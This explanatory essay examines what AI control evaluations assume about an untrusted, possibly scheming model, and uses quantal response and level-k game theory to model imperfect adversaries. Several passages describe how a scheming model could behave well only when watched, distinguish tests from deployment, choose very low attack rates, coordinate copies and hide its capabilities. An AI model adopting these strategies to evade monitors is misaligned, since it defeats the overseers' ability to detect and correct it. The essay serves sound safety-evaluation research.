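# How much strategic sophistication control evaluations should assume in an untrusted AI model

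## What a control evaluation assumes about the model it tests

A control evaluation tests how much harm an AI model could cause under a given set of safeguards if it were trying to cause harm. Companies let language models write software, run experiments and operate computers for hours with little supervision, but nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims by inspecting it. Good behaviour is weak evidence of those aims, because a model might behave well only while people are watching. AI safety researchers say a model is scheming if it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. An untrusted model is one whose developers cannot rule out scheming.

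AI control is the branch of safety research that does not assume a model is aligned. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that developers should choose safeguards that prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if their models are misaligned and deliberately try to defeat those safeguards. This is less demanding than proving that a model is aligned, and people can test whether a developer has done it.

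The figure that comes out of such a test is conditional: it is the chance of harm given that the model is scheming. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show where it fits by splitting the overall risk into three factors:

P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes)

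A control evaluation helps estimate only the last factor. Suppose evaluators find that a scheming model would succeed 30% of the time, and the developers put the chance that their model is scheming at 1%. The overall risk is then 0.3%, so quoting 30% as the risk of using the model overstates it by a factor of a hundred. A low success rate also doesn't show that the model is well-intentioned, because a malicious model that couldn't carry out its plans would have a low success rate too.

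### Who plays the adversary

A scheming model that suspected a test would have every reason to behave well, so evaluators cannot just give the model work and wait for it to misbehave. As in security work, they use a red team, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a group of people or automated systems that pretend to be an adversary to find a system's weak points. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes how the red team in a control evaluation builds substitutes for a subversive model. The substitutes attempt stand-in harms, such as smuggling out dummy data, and the developers measure how often they succeed.

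Balesni and colleagues add a blue team and a judge. The blue team describes the safeguards and argues that they would hold, and the red team proposes an attack to show that they would not. The judge then decides whether the harm is serious enough to matter and whether the attack is fair. The rounds continue until the red team has no further proposal that the judge will accept. The result depends heavily on what counts as fair, and to decide that, the judge needs some view of what the real model could know, work out and carry through.

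Developers can learn something about the model from a red team's failure only if the red team is the better attacker. Balesni and colleagues make this an explicit condition of the whole argument and give some reasons why it may hold. A red team can try an attack, watch it fail and try again, whereas a model's failed attempt will probably expose it. The red team can also read the company's security protocols, use search engines and enlist weaker AI models that the developers trust. But Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to demonstrate that a red team is the stronger side, and they doubt that the condition can hold for sufficiently capable systems. They were writing in 2024, when the best publicly known agents could handle tasks that take a person up to about half an hour, and the condition has become harder to accept since then.

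Results also depend on the red team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that they vary significantly with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use, and that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. A result such as "the attack succeeded 2% of the time" is therefore incomplete without a description of the attacker. A large part of that description is the attacker's strategic sophistication: how deeply it reasons about its overseers, how far ahead it plans, how consistently it pursues one aim and how often it errs.

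### Some terms from game theory

Game theory has terms for describing opponents of varying skill. A game consists of players, their available strategies, and the payoff to each player from every combination of strategies. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the other side does. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023), a set of university lecture notes, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Against an opponent who plays rock one time in six, paper one time in three and scissors half the time, rock and scissors each earn 1/6 on average, while paper loses 1/3. Rock and scissors are therefore both best responses, and playing paper is a mistake.

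That opponent is playing a mixed strategy, meaning it picks among its options with set probabilities. Mixing helps when an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. In rock-paper-scissors, Bart Simpson always plays rock and loses to his sister every time, while a player who picks each option one time in three can expect to break even against anybody. Nachbar also describes an American submarine captain who reportedly used dice to randomise the sharp turns used to check whether another submarine was following.

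In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to play each move with equal probability. Players must meet a high standard to be in equilibrium, because each must respond without error to the strategies the others are actually using.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. General-sum games drop that restriction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that many of the games theorists now discuss combine conflict with coordination, so the players sometimes gain by working together and sometimes by competing. A model and its developers could well be in such a game. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and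 colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of AI testing in which both sides get 0 if the evaluator decides against using the AI. If the evaluator uses the AI and it misbehaves, the AI gets 1 and the evaluator gets −1. If it complies, the evaluator gets 1 and the AI gets less than 1, possibly 0. The payoffs do not always cancel out, so an outcome can be good for the evaluator and no worse for the AI than not being used.

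The meaning of "worst case" depends on whether the game is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, an attacker that plays its best response to the defender's strategy does as much damage as any attacker could. In a general-sum game it may do less, because the attacker has its own objective and the most damaging action may not be the best way to achieve it. Evaluators who score the red team only on harm done are in effect assuming a zero-sum game.

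### The assumptions on Shlegeris's list

Most control research has assumed an adversary with close to the maximum strategic sophistication. In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on much of this research, listed seven assumptions this involves in Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*. "Conservative" here means erring toward crediting the model with too much skill. The assumptions fall fairly naturally under depth, planning and consistency, noise, and knowledge.

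Evaluators make two assumptions about the depth of the model's strategic thinking. The first is that the model is very good at working out how to get past its overseers and can do this without leaving a trace, for instance within a single forward pass, the computation that produces a language model's next fragment of text. A clever person who knows some mathematics and game theory can often find a near-optimal strategy against the safeguards Shlegeris expects developers to use in under an hour. The second assumption is that the model picks Schelling points perfectly. A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that stands out to people who must all make the same choice without talking to each other, as two friends who lose touch in a city might both head for the main station. To find one, a player has to think about what the others will think of. Shlegeris is unsure how good models at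 the level of top human experts would be at this.

Evaluators also assume that the model is always trying to subvert the safeguards and that its copies all follow one coordinated strategy. The assumption about coordination is a strong one, because a company may run thousands of copies at once, each working on its own task with no memory of what the others did. The copies face a coordination game among themselves as well as a game of conflict with the developers, and evaluators assume that they have already solved the coordination game. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* on the web forum LessWrong, one participant said that work exploring any assumption other than that the AI is trying to subvert the safeguards is not control work. That requirement doesn't specify how consistently the AI is trying.

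The list has no separate entry for planning horizon, which is how long a chain of actions a model can carry out towards one goal. Evaluators set the assumed horizon indirectly, through the length of the tasks they choose. Redwood Research counts this among the concerns about the whole method, because a real model might pursue a strategy for longer than any test can simulate.

Evaluators assume that the model can follow a mixed strategy with almost no noise, even if the strategy requires it to act on a plan with a probability of only 0.01%. Over ten thousand tasks, a model that achieves this rate will act once on average. If it acts at 0.1% instead, it will act ten times on average, giving its overseers ten chances to notice.

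The remaining two assumptions are that the model knows exactly which safeguards are in use and that it knows a lot about the mix of tasks it will face. Cryptographers make a similar assumption when they design a cipher as if the enemy knows the system. Such knowledge is separate from strategic skill, because a model can have either without the other, but the two are easy to confuse when interpreting a test result.

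Shlegeris thinks all seven could plausibly be true of some future model while control is still useful, but does not think most of the risk lies in situations where they are all true.

### Granting the plan, measuring the execution

Even with all the assumptions listed, these evaluations stop short of worst-case analysis, because nobody assumes that the model is arbitrarily good at carrying out a plan. Some output that a capable model could produce would surely get past every safeguard and do great damage. If evaluators assumed that the model would find it, they would have to report certain disaster every time, and there would be nothing to test. As Shlegeris puts it, planners have to be non-conservative somewhere, or there is no planning to do.

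Evaluators assume the model has a good plan and measure how well it can execute it. While preparing, the red team can take its time, study the kinds of task that will come up, rehearse, and use game theory to calculate how often the model should act. It isn't allowed to see the specific tasks used in the test. When those arrive, the model has to produce each action by itself and adapt the plan to the task. The evaluators use the fraction of attempts that succeed as their estimate of the risk.

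Shlegeris regrets the name "control evaluation" for such tests and proposes "black-box plan-conservative control evaluations", which is clumsier but more exact. The evaluators treat the model as a black box, judging it by its inputs and outputs, and they are conservative only about the plan. They divide things this way largely for practical reasons. A fairly ordinary capability test can measure how well a model executes a given plan, but it is very hard to measure depth of hidden reasoning, or skill at finding Schelling points, without teaching it to the model in the process.

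Control evaluations do not fully separate the planning they assume from the execution they measure. A red team can discover tricks that the model would never have found and train the model to use them, which makes the measured skill higher than it would be in practice. The measured skill can also be too low if the model hides its ability during the test. The final figure therefore combines a generous assumption about planning with a fallible measurement of execution, and it is not a strict upper limit on the risk. A Redwood Research author once thought of control evaluations as a procedure that turns a red team and some computing power into a reliable bound, but gave up that view after working through the judgement calls behind each step.

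### One set of safeguards, two figures

An invented case shows how much the assumption about the adversary can change the result. A company's model handles ten kinds of task. The red team has trained a copy of it to attempt a stand-in harm in each kind. On fresh tasks, these attempts succeed 1% of the time for nine kinds of task and 30% of the time for the tenth. These rates measure how well the model carries out an attempt, and everyone at the company accepts them. The company will go ahead if a scheming model that makes one attempt would succeed less than 5% of the time.

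If the model best-responds, it makes its attempt in the tenth kind of task and the risk is 30%. If it chooses among the ten at random, the risk is the average of the ten rates, which is 3.9%. With the same safeguards and data, the company should stop under the first assumption and go ahead under the second. A model that finds the weak spot half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other nine, succeeds 15.5% of the time. The risk also depends on how consistently the model makes attempts. If it chooses at random and makes an attempt at only one opportunity in ten, it succeeds at 0.39% of opportunities.

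The figures also don't show why the model fails. A model might miss the tenth kind of task because it does not know that the safeguards are weak there, or because it knows and chooses carelessly. It might also avoid that kind of task on purpose because it wrongly guesses that its overseers would be watching for it there. Its success rate is then 1%, which is worse than if it had not considered its overseers at all. Each of these models would improve in a different way with more information or more skill, so a developer who wants to know how long the reassuring figure will last needs to know which one it has.

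Kovařík and colleagues work through a related calculation for a coding assistant. They ask whether the assistant is misaligned, which comes before the question of how much harm it could do, but their result depends on the adversary in the same way. The evaluator starts out thinking it 50% likely that the assistant is misaligned, runs 1,000 tests, and deploys it on 10,000 tasks only if it never misbehaves in testing. If a misaligned assistant misbehaves 1% of the time regardless of circumstances, it has almost no chance of passing (0.99 to the power of 1,000), and a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant is strategic and can always tell a test from real work, it behaves well in every test, so a clean record leaves the evaluator's estimate at 50%.

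Another case is a strategic assistant that cannot tell tests from real work, so it must choose one rate of misbehaviour, p, for both. If it gains nothing from complying, its best choice is the p that maximises (1 − p)^1000 × p, the chance of passing multiplied by the rate of misbehaviour afterwards. This p is 1 in 1,001. The assistant then passes the tests about 37% of the time, and once at work it writes insecure code on about ten of the 10,000 tasks. By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who sees a clean record should still think it about 27% likely that the assistant is misaligned. A thousand clean tests can therefore leave that probability at almost zero, about a quarter or a half, depending on what the evaluator believes about the assistant's skill and knowledge.

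Developers sometimes state such beliefs openly. In a 2025 review of its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, to be very low but not completely negligible. The company was moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage. A control evaluation would measure the model's ability to carry out sabotage. But evaluators working from Shlegeris's list would have assumed from the start that the model had consistent dangerous goals, whereas Anthropic counted the lack of such goals in the model's favour.

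## Modelling an adversary that makes mistakes

In the invented case with ten kinds of task, a best-responding model always attacks the weak spot, and one that chooses at random does so one time in ten. A real adversary probably falls between these two, and probably makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones. Game theorists describe such a player with quantal response, a model in which the player chooses better options more often but doesn't always choose the best one.

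Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychology experiments in which people compared the strength of two lights or two sounds. Their answers became more random as the difference shrank. In a game, the expected payoff of an option takes the place of the strength of a light or sound.

### The formula

Suppose an adversary has several options, and option j would bring it an expected payoff of U_j. In the most common version of quantal response, called logit, it picks option j with probability

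P(j) = exp(λU_j) / Σ exp(λU_k)

where Σ adds up the terms for all the options. The rationality parameter, λ, sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At λ = 0 every term equals 1, so the adversary picks all its options equally often. As λ rises towards infinity, the term for the best option outgrows the others and the adversary becomes a perfect chooser.

Dividing the probability of one option by that of another gives exp(λ × the difference between their payoffs). Only differences matter, so adding 100 to the value of every option would change nothing. Each extra unit that a mistake costs also makes it rarer by the same factor, which is why expensive mistakes are so much rarer than cheap ones. An adversary whose three options are worth 6, 4 and 1 to it would behave like this:

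| λ | Picks the option worth 6 | Picks the option worth 4 | Picks the option worth 1 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 5.57 |
| 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 5.68 |
| Infinity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

At λ = 0.77, the adversary misses the best option 19% of the time but loses only 7% of what a perfect chooser would gain, because most of its mistakes are choices almost as good as the best one. An evaluator who only counted mistakes would underestimate how dangerous it is.

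The same formula describes an adversary that misjudges what its options are worth and always takes the one that looks best. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the two descriptions are equivalent if the error on each payoff comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. A larger λ then means smaller errors.

In the example with ten kinds of task, the payoff can be the chance of success, which is 0.30 for the weak spot and 0.01 for every other kind. With λ = 7.6, a value that Wu and colleagues cite from experiments on people, the model attacks the weak spot half the time and the risk is 15.5%, as calculated earlier. If the evaluators divide each of the nine well-guarded kinds into eleven narrower ones, those kinds contribute 99 terms to the sum instead of nine, and the model attacks the weak spot only 8% of the time. The risk falls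 to 3.4%, below the company's limit of 5%, although the safeguards are no better.

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) traces oddities of this kind to the assumption that the errors on different options are independent, though similar options might well attract similar errors. An evaluator who uses the formula has to justify the list of options as well as the value of λ.

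### When both sides make mistakes

The formula takes payoffs as given, but in a game they depend on what the other side does. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, dealt with this by defining quantal response equilibrium, in which both sides choose noisily and each correctly predicts how often the other will pick each option. An analyst can look for such an equilibrium by guessing both sides' choice probabilities, working out the expected payoffs, putting them into the formula and checking whether it returns the original guess. As the errors shrink to zero, a quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

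A game that the economist Jack Ochs tested in the laboratory shows how Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium differ. Row and Column each pick A or B. Row gets 4 if both pick A and 1 if both pick B, and Column gets 1 if the choices differ. In the Nash equilibrium, Row picks A 50% of the time regardless of the size of Row's own prize, because Column could exploit any other rate. Column picks A 20% of the time. In rounds 33 to 48, Row players picked A 61.0% of the time and Column players 30.2%. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) fitted a quantal response equilibrium to these rounds and got rates of 61.4% and 30.1%. In this equilibrium, the larger prize attracts Row to A, and Column avoids A, but less strongly than a perfect player would.

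Small errors can also build on each other. In the traveller's dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower of the two claims, with a bonus for whoever claimed less and a penalty for whoever claimed more. Perfect players undercut each other down to the lowest claim allowed. If each expects the other to make mistakes, a higher claim can earn more, which gives the other a reason to claim more too. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that for some payoffs nearly all claims in the resulting equilibrium are close to the maximum.

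If a company fixes its safeguards in advance and the untrusted model responds to them, evaluators can use the one-sided formula instead of the equilibrium. The equilibrium is for cases in which each side adapts to the other. It makes the strong assumption that both sides, though they choose carelessly, correctly predict each other's carelessness. Game-theoretic models that combine noise with limited depth of reasoning drop that assumption.

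### Estimating λ

Researchers usually estimate λ by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose the adversary with options worth 6, 4 and 1 makes 100 choices and picks them 81, 17 and 2 times. For each candidate λ, the analyst adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the formula gives to the 100 choices. The total is about −110 at λ = 0 and −90 at λ = 2, and it peaks at −55 when λ is 0.76. At the peak, the expected gain under the formula equals the adversary's actual average gain of 5.56. Even one choice of a worse option rules out an infinite λ, because a perfect chooser would never have made it.

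Estimates of λ from small samples are unreliable. Turocy simulated Ochs's game with a true λ of 1.5 and estimated λ from 50 rounds at a time. Over 100 simulations, the average estimate was almost exactly 1.5, but individual estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2. The estimate also depends on the method. For the last four rounds of Ochs's real experiment, one method gave an effectively infinite λ, which means Nash equilibrium, while another gave 0, which means random choice.

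The two methods give different results because, in those four rounds, the players in both roles picked the option with the higher expected payoff less than half the time. The method that compares choices directly with payoffs therefore detects no tendency to choose the better option. The other method finds the equilibrium closest to the observed play, which here was the Nash equilibrium.

λ also depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. It always appears multiplied by a payoff, so if the payoffs are ten times larger, a λ ten times smaller gives the same probabilities. An adversary with λ = 0.77 and options worth 60, 40 and 10 would make a mistake only about once in five million choices. The 7.6 that Wu and colleagues cite is for payoffs that run from 0 to 1, and it corresponds to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 10. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs from different experiments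 into 1982 US cents to make their estimates comparable.

Converting units may not be enough, because people's errors can grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues (2005) say that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite an experiment in which choices varied as much at high stakes as at low ones, whereas a fixed λ predicts less variation at high stakes. Goeree and colleagues (2018) saw no reason to expect a λ that predicts well in one experiment to do so in another with different people and payments. Haile and colleagues observe that researchers who study several versions of a game typically estimate a new λ for each.

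Nobody knows what an untrusted model would count as a payoff. Its choices reveal only the product of the payoffs and λ, which measures how carefully it chooses. A model that cares little about a goal but chooses carefully therefore looks the same as one that cares a lot but chooses carelessly. So a λ measured in a game for points is a poor guide to how carefully the same model would choose when attempting sabotage.

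### Whether the equilibrium model can fail

Quantal response equilibrium often fits experimental data much better than Nash equilibrium does. Haile and colleagues questioned how much this proves, showing that if researchers can choose any error distribution, quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any finite game, provided that every option has some chance of being picked. This holds even if the errors must be independent and average zero, as long as their distributions can differ between options.

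Goeree and colleagues show how to construct errors of judgement that make a player choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 2 at any given rate. Suppose the player judges the better option correctly, but overestimates the worse one by 2 nine times in ten and underestimates it by 18 one time in ten. These errors average zero, but the player still picks the worse option 90% of the time, because in those cases it seems to be worth 3.

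Most applied work rules out such tricks by assuming that errors are independent and follow the same distribution. Haile and colleagues accept that this assumption makes the model testable. How testable it is depends on the game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Goeree and colleagues concede that quantal response equilibrium can explain any rate of cooperation below one half in that game, so the game is a weak test of the model.

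The 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues was a reply to an earlier draft of this criticism. Instead of restricting the errors, it restricts the choice probabilities themselves. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, players satisfy four conditions:

- Interiority: they pick every option with some probability above zero.
- Continuity: their probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change.
- Responsiveness: they pick an option more often if its payoff rises and nothing else changes.
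- Monotonicity: they pick an option with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

In one version of a matching game like Ochs's, these conditions require Row to pick the first option at least half the time and Column to pick it between a sixth and a half of the time. Only 16.7% of all possible combinations of choice rates satisfy both requirements. The conditions also imply that Row will pick the first option more often if its prize for matching there goes up, as laboratory experiments have found. In the Nash equilibrium, Row's rate stays the same.

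The two groups agree on the mathematics. Haile and colleagues list the four conditions among several promising ways to test the model, and Goeree and colleagues accept that without restrictions it can fit anything. A good fit is evidence for the model only to the extent that the data could have violated the restrictions. Friedman and Mauersberger have since narrowed the predictions further in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* by adding conditions that treat players and actions symmetrically.

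Real players break some of the conditions. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) had people play matching games with varying prizes and asked what they expected the other player to do. Responsiveness held throughout, but monotonicity failed in one of the two roles, where players whose beliefs fell in a certain range picked the worse option more often than the better one. Friedman and Ward think this is because extra winnings mattered less to these players the more they already stood to win.

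The players' beliefs were noisy as well. Friedman and Ward calculated how people would have played if they had responded perfectly to their stated beliefs, and how they would have played if they had held correct beliefs but chosen noisily. Both results differed considerably from what people did. An untrusted model with wrong beliefs about the safeguards could likewise fail, however high its λ.

### An audit of language models at play

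Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) tried to measure λ for language models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Seven models played 1,855 games of five types, including a bluffing game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an auction. The first release reported that the models' bluffing converged on an equilibrium rate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later withdrew many of their results after checking them against the raw transcripts.

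In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 and the bluffer loses 4, but a false accusation costs the accuser 2 and earns the accused 2. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a higher number, so they bluff two-thirds of the time when their number is 3 or less. Five of the models gave enough real answers to compare with this:

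| Model | Bluffing rate with a number of 3 or less | Fitted λ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 0.53 (0.47–0.58) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.77 (0.70–0.86) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 0.62 (0.56–0.68) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 1.11 (0.93–1.31) |

Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated λ from a payoff formula that differs from the payoffs the models were playing for, and they warn against reading it as a measure of rationality. GPT-4o-mini has the highest λ of the five models, but this doesn't show that it is the most rational.

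They also tested whether λ helps to predict behaviour. They fitted several rules to 70% of the games and used them to predict whether the models bluffed in the rest. The simplest rule, a single bluffing rate for each model that ignores payoffs and the opponent, predicted as well as or better than every equilibrium and quantal response rule they tried. For GPT-4o-mini, the single rate gave the model's actual decisions a typical probability of 70%. Quantal response gave them 50%, no better than a coin toss, and did little or no better than that for the other four models.

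A constant rate of two-thirds, taken from the equilibrium, did about as well as the fitted rate for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, but only because those models' own rates were close to two-thirds. The equilibrium strategy for when to bluff matched the models' decisions between 29% and 56% of the time. Claude Haiku did roughly the reverse of that strategy, bluffing 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3.

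This is a reason to test any estimate of λ for an untrusted model against a simpler explanation, such as a fixed rate of attempts regardless of payoffs. It doesn't show that language models in general ignore payoffs. None of the seven models is among today's strongest, and their providers have withdrawn two of them.

A habit may not carry over to a new setting either. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same bluffing game in drier language and kept the payoffs the same, Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 59%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 8% to 65–67%. The cause of the rise is uncertain because the new versions left out the word "bluff" and displayed the range of permitted claims differently.

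### Outputs that were never choices

The most serious fault in the first release was technical, not strategic. The models could produce at most 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, and those that reason at length before answering often used up the limit and returned nothing. The program that read the answers then filled in a fixed move without reporting a problem. In the bluffing game, the fixed move was to claim a 1, which can never be a bluff, and the program filled it in for 1,274 of Kimi K2 Thinking's 1,280 moves and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's.

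These false moves looked like strategy. By the last two rounds they had lowered the recorded bluffing rate to 34%, compared with 52% among real answers. The lower figure almost exactly matched the equilibrium rate in the first release, which was also wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma the program recorded an empty answer as a refusal to cooperate. Empty answers accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's moves, but the first release had reported well-timed defection and a λ of 1.10 for the model. In the auction the fixed move recorded for a missing answer happened to be the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer appeared to play perfectly.

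The false moves also raised the surviving models' ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points, because those models had beaten opponents that weren't really playing.

Control evaluations can have the same fault. If the red team's model runs out of tokens halfway through an attack and the scoring program records a failed attack, the measured risk is too low. A developer who later gives the same model a larger token allowance could face a far more capable adversary.

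### Separating randomness from error

Apparent noise can come from measurement artefacts like these, and also from sampling. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and software then draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them, as 1/λ does in the quantal response formula. The person running the model normally chooses the temperature, so variation from sampling is weak evidence about the model's judgement.

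Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran all their main games at temperature 1, so their values of λ reflect both the models' preferences and the randomness of sampling. They tried four temperatures with Claude Haiku, ten games at each, and its bluffing rate varied between 50% and 65% with no clear trend. They say that separating preferences from sampling would require access to the scores themselves.

Randomness isn't always a mistake, either, since an untrusted model following a mixed strategy would vary its behaviour on purpose.

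Errors of judgement need not look random. An adversary might overrate the option worth 4 and pick it every time over the one worth 6. Fitting the formula to its choices gives a λ of about 0.08, which is close to random choice, even though its choices never vary. The fitted formula matches the adversary's average gain but implies that it picks the option worth 4 only a third of the time. A defender who relied on the formula would expect blocking this option to affect a third of the attacks, when it would affect all of them.

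An evaluator can partly separate these sources of error. Reading the raw outputs before fitting anything exposes the artefacts, and presenting the same situation many times at a low temperature shows which mistakes persist when sampling adds little randomness. A mistake that persists could come from a false belief about the safeguards or from bad reasoning based on a true belief. Asking the model what it believes, as Friedman and Ward did with people, would help distinguish the two only if the model answered honestly.

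## Depth of reasoning about the other side

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that each side correctly predicts how the other will behave, mistakes included. Someone who meets an opponent for the first time usually can't do that, and an untrusted model may never have seen how its overseers react. Two related theories, level-k and cognitive hierarchy, drop this assumption. In both, players reason a limited number of steps about each other, starting from a guess about how a non-strategic player would act.

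### Counting the steps

Both theories start with a level-0 player, who does not reason about anybody else. In level-k, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If a(k) is the choice of a level-k player and BR stands for "best response to", then

a(k) = BR(a(k − 1))

and the choice of a(0) determines everything that follows. Players above level 0 act sensibly given their beliefs. Their beliefs are usually wrong, because each of them thinks that everybody else is exactly one step behind.

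Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, gave players somewhat better beliefs. A level-k player in a cognitive hierarchy expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of level-h players in the population, a level-k player believes the share to be

g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

for each h below k. Such players know the relative numbers of shallower players but overlook anyone who thinks as deeply as they do, or more deeply. Camerer and colleagues usually let f follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, in which a single number, τ, is the average number of steps. They chose it because each further step becomes rarer relative to the one before, as one would expect if working memory limits people.

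The standard illustration is a game in which everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to pick 0. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. The table continues the sequence under both theories, with τ set at 1.5 for the cognitive hierarchy. It leaves out the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.

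| Level | Guess in level-k | Guess in a cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.3 |

A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

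If a population matched the right-hand column, the average guess would be about 33.5 and the winning number about 22.3. The deepest thinkers in that column would be almost exactly right. A level-5 player who followed the middle column would guess 6.6 and lose to people who had thought much less, because each extra step of level-k reasoning moves the player's beliefs further from how the others actually play. So deeper reasoning makes a player more dangerous only if the other side also reasons that deeply.

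### How deep people go

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 people, who played four rounds for a prize of about $13 a round. In four sessions the target was two-thirds of the average, and the first guesses averaged 36.7. The best guess was therefore about 24.5, close to level 2.

Nagel divided the scale into bands around 50, 33, 22 and so on, with gaps between them. Almost half of the guesses fell in the bands for levels 1 and 2, and few fell in the gap between those two. At most a tenth were at level 3 or deeper. Nobody guessed 0 in these sessions or in three others with a target of one-half. The average first guess fell to 27.1 with the one-half target, so people were responding to the rules and not just picking numbers they liked.

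Guesses also fell from round to round, but Nagel found that players were adjusting to what they had just seen, not learning to think more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was still two steps in every round. An evaluator who watches a model improve over repeated attempts could mistakenly credit it with deeper reasoning when it has only learned from feedback.

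A guess of 22 doesn't prove that a player thought about level-1 players. A player might notice that no number above 67 can do better than 67, assume that nobody will go higher, and treat the remaining numbers as equally likely. The expected average is then 33.3 and the best guess is again 22.2. To tell these ways of thinking apart, Costa-Gomes and Crawford had 88 people play 16 two-person guessing games, with different limits and targets for each player and no feedback between games. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that 43 of the 88 matched one rule exactly in at least seven games. Of these, 20 matched level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 equilibrium play. The results favoured level-k over the elimination of bad options. But after a stricter check, Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 33 of the 88 unclassified, mostly because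 their guesses showed no recognisable pattern.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ in 24 data sets from guessing games and got a median of 1.61. They found that values between 1 and 2 accounted for the results of nearly 100 games, and suggested 1.5 as a reasonable guess for other games. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, fitted the same theory to ten data sets from other two-player games and estimated τ at between 0.70 and 0.76, about half as large. The share of people at level 0 is 22% if τ is 1.5 and 48% if it is 0.73.

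### Depth and noise together

The figure may be this low partly because only level-0 players make mistakes in Camerer and colleagues' version. If a thoughtful person makes a careless choice, the fitting procedure can account for it only by raising the estimated share of people who don't think about others at all.

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared theories that differ in how they treat mistakes and depth of reasoning, using 13,863 choices from 142 games that people played without a chance to learn from earlier rounds. They fitted each theory to nine-tenths of the games, tested its predictions on the rest, and repeated this with different divisions. Two of the theories had noise that depends on payoffs but no fixed limit on depth. Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy had limited depth but simpler errors. Which of the two approaches predicted better varied between data sets.

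The best of the five existing theories was quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994. Its players are at levels 0, 1 and 2, and those above level 0 choose by the quantal response formula instead of always taking the best option. On the combined data, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy gave people's choices about 10^90 times the probability that random choice would, and quantal level-k gave them about 10^109 times. These factors are multiplied over many choices, so the advantage of quantal level-k per choice was at most about 3%.

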